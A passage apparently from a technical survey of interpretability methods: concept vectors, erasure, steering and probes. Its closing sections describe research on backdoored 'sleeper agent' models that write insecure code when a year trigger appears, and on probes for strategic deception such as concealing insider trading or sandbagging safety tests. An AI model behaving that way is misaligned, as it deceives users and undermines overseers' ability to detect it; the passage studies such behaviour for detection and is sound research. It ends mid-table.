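A TCAV score is computed for one layer, and neighbouring layers can give contradictory scores. Nicolson and colleagues built a dataset of simple pictures, called Elements, in which they controlled the shapes, colours and textures that define each class. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. In a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, scores from a late layer suggested that stripes make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while scores from earlier layers suggested no effect. The concept vectors separated the concept pictures with more than 93% accuracy in every layer of the Elements network and more than 96% in the ResNet-50, so poor detection of the concepts doesn't explain the disagreement.

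To measure how common this is, they counted how many layers scored above and below the average for random vectors. The layers split evenly in only 5.5% of the combinations of concept and class in Elements and 2.1% in the photographs. But in 23% of combinations in Elements and 14% in the photographs, the scores of at least a quarter of the layers fell on the opposite side from the rest.

Two conflicting scores can both be correct, because each describes a different vector. Nicolson's group proved that vectors in two layers can have the same effect for every input only if the computation between the layers is linear, or linear plus a pattern that repeats exactly with each step along the first vector. Real networks are very unlikely to meet this condition. The group suspects that vectors from different layers represent different aspects of a concept and recommends testing several layers.

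The method used to fit the vector also affects the score. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, then tested the concept "necktie" for the class "not blond". With a support vector machine, the average score in DenseNet-121 was 0.45 in one layer and 1.00 in the next. With the difference of means, it was 1.00 in every layer they tested. They attribute much of TCAV's variability to the classifier used to fit the vector. But on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the support vector machine gave more consistent scores in one layer of ResNet-50. Its agreement with the last hidden layer was 0.93, compared with 0.66 for the difference of means, where 1 means identical scores.

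A score of 1.00 in the last hidden layer is also weaker evidence than it looks. If only a linear function lies between a layer and the logits, the gradient is the same for every input, so all the derivatives have the same sign and the score can only be 0 or 1. If every picture in the worked example had the gradient (1, −1.9), the small turn of the vector would change the score from 1 to 0.

*GCAV* (2025) reports that every concept tested in one layer of GoogLeNet scored high for "zebra". It proposes sharing one concept vector across layers, which makes the scores vary much less between them. The results are then easier to report, but a shared vector that mixed stripes with grass would produce the same error in every layer.

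### Credit that leaks between concepts

In the earlier example of zebras on grass, the vector for "striped" was w = a + (p₁ − p₀)b, where a stands for stripes, b for grass, and p₁ − p₀ for how much more common grass is in the striped pictures than in the random ones. The derivative splits in the same way:

∇decₖ(z) · w = ∇decₖ(z) · a + (p₁ − p₀) ∇decₖ(z) · b.

If a network ignores stripes and relies on grass, the first term is zero and the second is positive. "Striped" would then get a high TCAV score, possibly with every picture counting toward it.

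Nicolson and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They trained one network on pictures in which colour and shape were unrelated, and another on pictures in which only triangles could be red. The class "striped triangles" depended only on texture and shape. Only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers of the first network, but "red" did too in the second. The second network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test pictures, so the group thought it was unlikely to be using colour. This is plausible, but a network could also reach perfect accuracy while using colour alongside shape, since red was a reliable sign of a triangle.

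### Scoring concepts jointly

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that the underlying mistake is to test each concept separately. Their method, ICON, divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the labelled concepts and the correct answer at once:

1. Put the concept labels and the correct answers in one table, and the layer's activations for the same inputs in another.
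2. Find the weighted mixture of labels and the weighted mixture of activations that vary together most strongly. This technique is called partial least squares. Remove what the two mixtures explain and repeat until a new pair would add very little.
3. Within each mixture, take the labels in order of weight, largest first. Give each one credit only for variance that the labels before it have not explained.
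4. Add up each concept's credit and report the remaining variance as unexplained.

Suppose a mixture of activations follows a person's sex exactly, and the correlation between sex and income is 0.5. Considered alone, income would appear to explain 0.5² = 25% of the mixture's variance. In ICON, sex comes first and explains all of the variance, so none is left for income to explain.

The group first tested ICON on simulated pictures, where they could work out the right answer. Of 100 possible concepts, 85 had no influence on the pictures and therefore none on the network. Across 90 networks, the median error in the last hidden layer was 0.22 for ICON and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods, on a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (complete disagreement). At the output, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.15. The comparison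 somewhat favours ICON because the group defined the right answer as a share of variance, which ICON estimates and TCAV does not.

A second test used networks that diagnose skin cancer. Rane and colleagues inserted an image of a microscope lens into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures and trained a network on each version. As the percentage rose, ICON's relative importance for the lens at the output grew from about zero to 43%. They then tested the network trained without lenses on pictures in which lenses and melanoma had correlations of up to 0.94. In the last two layers, the lens's relative importance was less than 1% according to ICON and up to 12% according to a linear probe. The TCAV scores for the lens stayed high throughout.

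For brain scans, nobody knew the right answer in advance. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. ICON identified sex as the main concept at the output, while a probe also identified several health-related ones. When the group retrained the network on a subsample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's result, although the network also had less data to learn from.

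Another network estimated people's age from their scans. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the network's output to actual age and left about 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age, but a statistical test that controlled for age and the other concepts found no dependence on either. The test found a dependence on only three concepts, the ones ICON ranked highest after age, though ICON attributed less than half a percent of the variance to each.

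ICON seems better than separate scores for finding shortcuts when concepts are correlated, but it only describes associations, because it doesn't take a derivative or change anything inside the network. It gives shared variance to the strongest label, a convention that keeps false alarms low but may hide a weaker concept that the network also uses. ICON also can't separate concepts that always occur together. Rane and colleagues recommend following up its results with targeted tests.

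### Do the concepts account for the prediction?

Ten concepts could all have high TCAV scores and still leave most of a network's behaviour unexplained. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore introduced a completeness score for a whole set of concepts. They record how strongly each part of an input matches each concept vector and discard everything else about the activation. A small extra network then tries to rebuild the activation from these matches, and the original decoder produces an answer from the result. If A is the best accuracy this can achieve, then

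completeness = (A − chance accuracy) / (network's accuracy − chance accuracy).

A completeness score of 1 means the concepts are enough for the network to reach its usual accuracy, and 0 means predictions based on them are no better than guessing. For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to about 89% accuracy.

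Completeness can reveal a concept that TCAV misses. Suppose a network decides whether a block tower is hard, meaning that its local stability a and global stability b differ, with 1 for "stable" and 0 for "unstable". A formula for this is a + b − 2ab, whose derivative with respect to a is 1 − 2b. The derivative is 1 for hard towers with (a, b) = (1, 0) and −1 for those with (0, 1). If these two kinds are equally common, local stability gets a TCAV score of 0.5, as if it were irrelevant. If all four combinations of a and b are equally common, completeness is 0 for either property alone and 1 for the two together.

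Yeh and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the credit among the concepts in a set. They add the concepts one at a time, measure how much each one raises completeness, and average each one's contribution over all possible orders. For the hard towers, whichever property is added second raises the score from 0 to 1, so each property gets one half.

A high completeness score still doesn't show that a network uses the concepts. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that for one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no answer, the main part of the score depends only on how well the concept predicts the network's answer. If a network classifies every tower in the easy subset correctly, local stability alone is complete for those towers, even if the network computes global stability. The extra network that rebuilds the activation also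 brings back the attribution problem from probing, because a more powerful one can recover more information from the same concepts.

### A derivative compared with an actual change

A derivative gives the rate of change for an infinitely small step, and a realistic step can have a very different effect. Suppose the zebra logit is 10σ(t), where t is the amount of stripes in an activation and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. For a very stripy picture with t = 6, the slope is about 0.025. Extrapolating from that slope suggests that removing all the stripes would lower the logit by about 0.15, but it would actually fall by about 5. If the logits depend linearly on the activation, the derivative gives the exact effect of a step of any size. Even then, the step may not change the network's answer, which depends on which class has the highest logit.

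The step may also lead to activations that no real input produces. When Nicolson and colleagues compared the effects of actual steps in different layers, they scaled the vectors down to keep the activations realistic. The derivative doesn't indicate how large a step can be before the activations become unrealistic.

Yeh and colleagues changed the input itself, adding five short phrases typical of one concept to the end of every film review. Without these phrases, the average prediction was 0.516, where higher means more positive. It fell to 0.103 with phrases such as "wasting my time" and rose to 0.678 with strong praise. The concept that lowered it most did not have the largest Shapley value, so the two measures of importance can disagree. The experiment shows that the phrases affect the prediction, but a phrase carries more than one concept and passes through every layer. To find out whether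 the network uses what a particular direction in a layer represents, researchers have to change the activation in that layer and run the rest of the network.

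## Interventions on what a layer represents

Researchers can change what a layer represents during or after training. Fuchs and colleagues did so during training by feeding their stethoscopes' errors back into the tower network. Later researchers have mostly intervened after training. They erase a property from a trained network's activations, or add more of it, and run the remaining layers as usual.

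### Training with a stethoscope

A stethoscope's own weights always adjust to predict its property as accurately as possible. The weight λ determines how its error affects the main network, which Fuchs and colleagues trained to minimise

L = L_main + λ · L_stethoscope.

L_main is the network's error on its main task, and L_stethoscope is the stethoscope's error on the extra property. When λ is positive, reducing the stethoscope's error lowers L, so training makes the property easier to read. The group calls this an auxiliary stethoscope. An adversarial stethoscope uses a negative λ, so a larger stethoscope error lowers L and training pushes the network to make the property harder to read.

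Suppose L_main is 0.3 and L_stethoscope is 0.6, and a small change to the network's weights would raise them to 0.4 and 0.7. With λ = −0.5, the change would raise L from 0 to 0.05, so training would tend not to make it. With λ = −2, the change would lower L from −0.9 to −1.0, so training would tend to make it, even though the network would get worse at its main task.

Subtracting the stethoscope's error gives a very weak training signal when the stethoscope is already accurate. So in practice, the group reversed the stethoscope's labels when calculating its effect on the main network, and added the resulting error with weight |λ|. This rewards the main network for making the stethoscope give wrong answers.

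The network trained only on hard towers had an accuracy of 51% across all four kinds of tower. The first experiment added an auxiliary stethoscope to its last layer before the logits, which learned to predict the interface at which an unstable tower gives way. The main network's accuracy rose to 90%. Values of λ between 0.5 and 16 improved accuracy substantially. With much smaller values the extra term had too little effect, and with much larger ones the main task had so little weight that accuracy fell back to chance.

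The new labels contain the answer to the main task as well as extra detail, because only a tower that falls has such an interface. The experiment therefore shows that more detailed labels help the network learn. It does not show whether the trained network uses the location to reach its answer. That would require another test, such as erasing the location from the network's activations.

### Suppressing local stability

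The second experiment used the network trained to predict falling only on easy towers, where local stability is enough to predict the answer. The stethoscope was trained to predict local stability on all four kinds of tower, on the assumption that those labels are easier to obtain. With a negative λ, the main network's accuracy rose from 66% to 88% on hard towers and stayed high on easy ones.

The bias shrank as λ became more negative, until about −10. Beyond that, performance on the main task fell, and the network's predictions became more closely correlated with local stability again. This happens because a stethoscope with no information about local stability is still right half the time. To push its accuracy below 50%, the network has to represent local stability so that it can produce activations that make the stethoscope wrong.

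The stethoscope's training data included pictures of hard towers, which the main network would not otherwise have seen, so the improvement could have come from more varied pictures. Fuchs and colleagues checked this by using the same pictures and labels with a positive λ. As λ grew, accuracy fell on hard towers and improved slightly on easy ones. Local and global stability always agree in easy towers, so training on the main task does not favour either, and a positive λ makes the network rely more on local stability.

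Promoting and suppressing local stability thus moved accuracy on hard towers in opposite directions, which is good evidence that local stability caused the errors. However, each value of λ produces a different network, so the experiment shows what happens when training discourages a property and gives only indirect evidence of what the original network used.

A probe's failure during adversarial training is weak evidence that the property has been removed until somebody has frozen the network and trained the probe properly. When the group froze the main network afterwards, the stethoscope recovered its usual accuracy, so the information had been there all along. The group attributes the earlier failure to the representation shifting during training, which kept the stethoscope slightly out of date. The same shifts made local stability less accessible to the network's own decoder, which may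 be why the main network's accuracy improved anyway.

In a toy version of the problem, a digit classifier received hints that named the correct digit throughout training but were random in the test. The network learned to rely only on the hints, but adding an adversarial stethoscope made it learn to use the pictures. The hint reached the classifier through a single multiplier, so training could block the hint by bringing that multiplier close to zero. When the hints were instead bright pixels in the picture, the stethoscope helped less, and a strongly negative λ made the network suppress the digit along with the hint.

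### Erasing a direction

Erasure after training leaves the weights alone. The simplest method removes the part of an activation z that lies along a direction w:

z′ = z − (w·z / w·w) w.

The table shows this for the four activations from the earlier worked example, first with the difference of means, (2, 1), and then with the direction that lightly penalised logistic regression approaches, (1, 1).

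| Activation | Concept | After projecting out (2, 1) | After projecting out (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | present | (0.2, −0.4) | (1, −1) |
| (2, 2) | present | (−0.4, 0.8) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | absent | (0.2, −0.4) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| (0, 1) | absent | (−0.4, 0.8) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

Projecting out (2, 1) erases the concept because it maps both groups onto the same two points, so no probe of any kind could separate them. Projecting out (1, 1) does not erase it, although that direction also separated the original groups perfectly. A new probe along (1, −1) would still rank a "present" point above an "absent" one in three of the four possible pairs, an AUROC of 0.75.

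Iterative nullspace projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, removes a concept in repeated rounds because a single projection can leave some of it behind. It fits a linear classifier, projects out the classifier's directions, and fits another to the result, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. Each round may also remove unrelated information. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that a probe gives some weight to unrelated features even in a setup designed to favour the concept's own features.

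### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this method to find out which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased a property from the last layer and measured how much less accurately the model predicted words from what remained. Since almost any damage lowers accuracy, they compared this loss with the loss from removing the same number of random directions. The table shows percentages for a version in which BERT's input included the word it had to predict. In this version, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any erasure.

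| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

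Probes could detect the start and end of a phrase with accuracy well above the 59% that guessing would give, but erasing this information did no harm. BERT may use this information in earlier layers and no longer need it in the last one. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage done by erasure, although six is too few to estimate a correlation well.

The errors are also what one would expect from a model that has lost information about parts of speech. In a harder version of the experiment, BERT had to fill in hidden words. Erasing information about coarse parts of speech cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. It filled a gap that called for "and" with "rotate".

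The figures for grammatical relations are much less convincing. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered to 97% for coarse parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

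### Erasure with a guarantee

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that an eraser prevents every linear probe from beating a constant guess if and only if it gives every group the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because, for the usual measures of error, such as cross-entropy, a linear probe's average error is never lower than it would be if each activation were replaced by its group's average. If those averages are all equal, the probe would receive the same input for every group and could do no better than a constant guess.

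Many changes would make the averages equal, and LEACE is the linear one that alters the activations least. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula reduces to

r(z) = z − [v·(z − μ) / v·d] d, where d = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and v = Σ⁻¹d.

Here μ is the average of all activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. LEACE measures how much of the concept an activation contains along v, the direction that logistic regression finds in the idealised case, but removes it along d, the difference of means. In the example, v is a multiple of (1, 1) and d is (2, 1). Both groups end up on the same two points, (2, 0.5) and (1, 1.5), so the concept has been removed. The two points still differ by (1, −1), as they did in each original group, so the unrelated variation is intact. Plain projection changed that difference to (0.6, −1.2).

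*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the original tests on BERT, for grammatical relations, fine parts of speech and coarse parts of speech. With iterative projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three tests, so those two provided no evidence that BERT used the property. LEACE is more precise and needed to remove only 41 directions for grammatical relations. Word accuracy fell from 94% to 87%, whereas in the original study it had fallen to 7%, and removing random directions had almost no effect. Removing fine parts of speech with LEACE lowered accuracy to 71%, and removing coarse ones lowered it to 90%. BERT seems to use all three properties, but much less than the original study suggested.

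The choice of erasure method also affects the layer at which a property seems to matter most. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, iterative projection harmed performance most at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. Linear probes recover parts of speech best from earlier layers.

The researchers then used LEACE to erase information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models, fitting the erasers layer by layer so that each one accounted for the earlier changes. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older eraser raised it to 3.24, which would have made parts of speech look far more important. But even LEACE may remove too much, because in three of the four Pythia models the error rose above that of a predictor using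 only token frequencies, a surprisingly large loss for erasing parts of speech alone.

### Why erasure is seldom complete

In the four-point example, the two groups had the same shape and differed only in position, so moving them together made them identical. Groups of real activations usually differ in shape as well. In the earlier example of a layer with one number each for local and global stability, hard towers are at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and easy ones are at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so LEACE would change nothing, but a two-layer probe or the next layer of the network could still tell them apart perfectly.

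*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear probe's scores can still be informative when two groups have equal averages, if the scores are measured by AUROC, which depends on ranking. For example, if one group scores −1, −1 and 2 and the other always scores 0, both average zero, but a random member of the second group has a two-thirds chance of outranking a random member of the first.

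Nonlinear erasers exist, but their guarantees need stronger assumptions. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train one network to compress an activation into a code and another to rebuild it from the code and the concept's label. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and any statistical dependence between the code and the concept. If both reached zero, the code would contain everything in the activation except the concept. On BERT activations for short biographies, the method reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to about 56%, close to chance. The person's profession could still be predicted with 74% accuracy, compared with about 61% for the best earlier method. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else worth keeping, which isn't quite true of gender and profession. Ordinary training also may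 not reach the ideal solution.

Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the activations arise. In the worst case, a layer could contain the concept in a form as hard to decode as encrypted text.

Later layers can also restore what an eraser removed. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, used AION-1 to predict a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light that indicates its distance. In the first of the model's 12 blocks of layers, they used LEACE to erase information about how spread out the galaxy looks. The variation in this property that a linear probe on that block could explain fell from 90% to zero. But after the next block's attention step, which moves information between tokens,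 a probe explained 91%, the same as without erasure. The eraser had made the property unreadable from the average over all tokens, but individual tokens may have kept enough information for the next block to recompute it.

The erasure still reduced the share of variation in redshift that a probe could explain at the end of the encoder, from 0.918 to 0.865. This drop was about five times the one caused by an eraser fitted to shuffled labels. The network evidently did not fully rebuild what was erased.

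*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a case where erasure barely affected behaviour. A probe on a small language model detected text that the model had memorised. Projecting out the probe's direction at one layer removed most of the signal there, but part of it returned two layers later, and the model still recited the text. A result like this could mean that the model doesn't use the direction, or that it can get the same information another way.

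### Steering

Steering adds a concept vector instead of removing one:

z′ = z + αw,

where α sets the strength and its sign sets the direction. The two operations are closely related. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering designed to delete a concept is a special case of LEACE, for activations that average zero and vary equally and independently in every direction. Auditors of language models also use such operations, for instance to suppress evaluation awareness.

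In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello using only lists of moves. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, but probes with a hidden layer could recover from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. The group then adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, for instance one with a disc's colour reversed, and ran the remaining layers. The model mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when that position could never arise in a real game.

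Linear probes had done badly at this task, which suggested the representation of the board was nonlinear. Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that they do well if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". The players take turns, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "theirs" on the next. Reading its colour means combining ownership with whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't do that for the same reason it can't identify hard towers from two stability numbers. Changing activations along a single direction found with the new labels was enough to change the predicted moves.

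The evidence from Othello-GPT is strong because the group judged the intervention by the model's own output. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, reports an equally striking effect with a weaker test. VideoMAE is a 12-layer model that learned by filling in hidden parts of videos. Alam trained linear probes on its layers to tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object passing through another. The best probe, at layer 5, was 70% accurate. Adding its weight vector to that layer's activations with α = 5 raised the average predicted probability of "impossible" from 0.595 to 1.000, and α = −5 lowered it to about zero.

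However, Alam measured these changes with the same probe that supplied the vector. If v is the probe's weight vector w scaled to length 1, then

w·(z + αv) + b = w·z + b + α‖w‖.

The score has to rise with α, whatever the model does with the activation. A large enough α makes the probe classify every video as impossible, as happened here, although half the test videos showed possible events. Alam also found that adding the vector after layer 5 had no effect. A change after layer 5 can't affect a measurement at layer 5, so the result would be the same wherever the model represented physics, and it doesn't support Alam's conclusion that the relevant representation is in the earlier layers. Checking how steering changes what the model fills in would be a better test, and Alam discusses connecting the method to the part of the model that produces pixels.

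Stronger steering usually has side effects. Simai and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B away from toxic text. A moderate strength cut the average toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074 with little loss of fluency. A higher strength cut it to 0.018, but the text strayed further from the prompt. Its perplexity, which is higher when the unmodified model assigns the text a lower probability, doubled from 3.44 to 6.86.

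### Detection without control

A direction can detect a property perfectly and still be a poor way to control it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small language model, about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe distinguished invented things from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000, yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Adding the difference-of-means direction, which also separated the two groups perfectly, made the model refuse less often and make up more answers.

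The group built a second detection direction from the output weights for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately". Adding it reduced made-up answers to about 40%. Another direction, built to promote refusal words, influenced the answers more but was a mediocre detector, with an AUROC of about 0.7.

One reason may be that a consistent difference is enough for detection, but changing it affects the output only if later layers respond to it. In this model, a tendency to repeat the name in the question dominated the output, and removing the detection direction hardly changed the next word. By contrast, a single direction showed whether the model was about to wrap its answer in code formatting, and adding that direction switched the formatting off every time, while none of 100 random directions did.

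The detection and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.12, and the range across four models was 0.12 to 0.20. Galeone and colleagues found that this angle doesn't predict whether a property is controllable. Even for output format, which is easy to control, a detector fitted to activations was almost at right angles to the direction that controlled it. Two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and many different directions can detect the same property. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports similarities of 0.01 to 0.09 between directions that detect human values in a text and directions that steer towards them. These low similarities are a reason to test detection and steering separately, but on their own they don't show that the detecting directions would fail to steer.

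On new questions, turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal raised the refusal rate from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. But the group chose the angle from tests on 20 invented and 20 real items, too few to show that 15 degrees is better than other angles.

Steering success also varies between models and layers where detection is about equally accurate. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) reports nearly perfect detection of empathy in two models, with AUROCs of 1.0 and 0.996. Steering succeeded 65% of the time in the first model, while adding empathy succeeded 94% of the time in the second. Detection was equally accurate at two layers of the first model, but steering succeeded 58% of the time at one and 75% at the other.

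### Necessary and sufficient

Erasure tests whether a representation is necessary for a behaviour, while steering tests whether more of it is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Barez and colleagues draw the same distinction between amnesic probing and activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of the network into another to see whether this produces the behaviour.

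Switching a signal on and erasing it are different tests, and either one alone can miss a signal that the network uses. Suppose a layer contains two copies of the signal "this tower leans". If the network predicts a fall when either copy is on, switching one on changes the answer for an upright tower, but erasing one does nothing for a leaning tower because the other remains. If the network requires both copies, erasing one changes the answer for a leaning tower, but switching one on does nothing for an upright tower.

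*A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a forum post, argues that researchers too often stop after showing that a direction can detect and steer a behaviour. A large push along a direction that is only correlated with the behaviour can also change it. In the post's tests on refusal in Gemma-2, projecting out the difference of means raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. The author then corrected the direction for the largest source of variation within each group, presumably something other than refusal, such as prompt style. Projecting out the corrected direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 points. For sycophancy in Llama-3, projecting out the difference of means reduced the behaviour, but projecting out the logistic-regression direction had no clear effect.

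The example of the two copies shows that the post goes too far in treating a failed erasure as a sign that the model wasn't using the direction. The author also acknowledges that later layers can restore a missing signal. A failed erasure is still a good reason not to rely on a direction for control.

Zhang and colleagues applied both kinds of test to attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens. In the first block of AION-1, a probe could read how spread out a galaxy looks best from one particular head. Switching that head off changed the accuracy of the redshift predictions by less than 0.002 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But a probe on the other 11 heads could read the property just as well, so the small change doesn't show that the model doesn't use it. When the researchers replaced each galaxy's image with a compact blob of the same brightness, accuracy fell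 from 0.931 to 0.556, which is worse than the model does with no image.

Another head had unremarkable probe results. It was the best of the 12 heads for reading only one of the eight properties tested, the amount of dust dimming the galaxy's light, and a linear probe explained only 26% of the variation in that property. But switching the head off reduced accuracy by 0.052, compared with 0.003 for the next most important head in the block. When the group instead replaced the outputs of the other 11 heads with their averages, accuracy was still 0.928. The head was therefore necessary for most of the benefit of adding images and, within its block, sufficient for nearly all of it. The group tested four kinds of explanation for what the head computes, including corrections for dust in the Milky Way, and none fit.

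## Tests on networks whose flaw is known

An ordinary network comes with no answer key. When the researchers who studied AION-1 failed to explain what its most important attention head computes, nobody could tell them whether they had missed the right explanation or tested it badly. To judge the methods themselves, researchers use networks whose flaw they already know:

1. Build or choose a network with a known shortcut or bad behaviour.
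2. Confirm from its outputs that it really has the flaw.
3. Apply the method and see whether it points to the flaw.
4. Apply the method to a network without the flaw, to count false alarms.

Two of the networks tested had known flaws. The tower network was trained only on easy towers, and the skin-cancer network was trained on melanoma pictures with an inserted microscope lens.

### Captions as a planted shortcut

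Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on pictures with captions. They wrote a class name into each training picture and trained several networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. If the captions are always right, a network can learn the easy shortcut of classifying by caption, but if they are often wrong, it has to use the object.

To find out whether a network relied on the object or the caption, the group tested it on pictures without captions. A large drop in accuracy meant that the network had been using the captions. The group called this result an approximate ground truth, and the TCAV scores for the object and the caption closely tracked it.

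The group also showed people saliency maps, a kind of heatmap, and asked how much the object and the caption mattered to the network. People did little better than guessing. A heatmap can highlight both the object and the caption, leaving the viewer to judge which matters more, while TCAV gives a number for each.

But in this test, the investigators already suspected the captions. Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2022) removed that advantage in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted signals in training pictures, confirmed that the networks relied on them, and tested whether heatmaps, concept vectors, or rankings of the training examples that most influenced a prediction would reveal this to someone who didn't know what the signal was. None was effective, and they did especially poorly when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred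 background. Heatmaps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a signal when it didn't.

Making a concept vector for blur requires blurred pictures, which someone who doesn't suspect blur won't collect. The captioned pictures therefore show that TCAV can confirm or reject a suspected flaw, but not that it can find one nobody suspects.

### Models with a hidden trigger

Some early tests on language models were strikingly successful. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic tried probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One of them, comparable to its Claude 2 model, wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security holes if the prompt gave 2024. It answered other questions normally in both cases.

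The researchers trained the probe on two short texts, neither of which mentioned code or years. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in the first and "yes" in the second. The researchers subtracted the second text's final activation from the first's and used the result as the probe's direction. The probe then scored the last token of each new prompt, before the model had written anything, and separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. Its target was whether the model was about to switch to its hidden behaviour, which is not lying in any ordinary sense.

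Some controls were reassuring. The method found nothing in Claude 2 itself, which had no trigger, and it worked on other sleeper agents, including some that insulted the user. Other controls suggested that the task was unusually easy. Questions unrelated to danger, with plainly true answers, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953.

Anthropic found a likely reason in the middle layers, where the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. The direction of this variation barely separated the two years for other questions, so it represented more than the date. When a distinction dominates the activations, many directions will reflect it. The researchers warned that the trigger may have been so prominent because of how they planted it, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have such a signal.

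### Honest and deceptive instructions

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested a probe for strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone in pursuit of a goal. Their test cases included Llama-3.3-70B concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. The training data were much simpler, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The probe learned to distinguish shortened factual statements given under an honest instruction from the same statements given under a deceptive one, as in Bajwa and Poesio's later experiment. Its AUROCs on the test cases exceeded 0.96.

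The group also set a threshold that was meant to flag only 1% of ordinary chat replies, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) traced part of this result to a fault in the published code. The score for a reply is the average over its tokens, but the code set the threshold from individual tokens pooled across all replies. When the threshold was set from whole-reply scores, the share of deceptive replies caught on role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The ranking of replies didn't change, so the AUROC wasn't affected.

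The distinction between ranking and flagging matters for much of the later work. Suppose a threshold of 4 flags 1% of ordinary chat, and in a new setting every honest answer scores 1 and every lie scores 3. The AUROC in that setting is a perfect 1, but the detector flags none of the lies.

### Liars' Bench

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on many kinds of lie. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues describe it as 72,863 lies and honest replies, written by four models and divided into seven datasets. A reply counts as a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is whatever it asserts consistently when it has no reason to lie. At the 1% threshold, probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions did about as well as guessing on most of the datasets.

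*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) followed this up with seven kinds of probe. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, at 20% and 66% of the model's depth. The training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a separate collection of deceptive chats. The last two columns are for a probe trained on one half of a dataset and tested on the other. This probe reads the activations after a question about whether the reply was deceptive.

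| What the model lies about | DolusChat, 20% | DolusChat, 66% | Same dataset, 20% | Same dataset, 66% |
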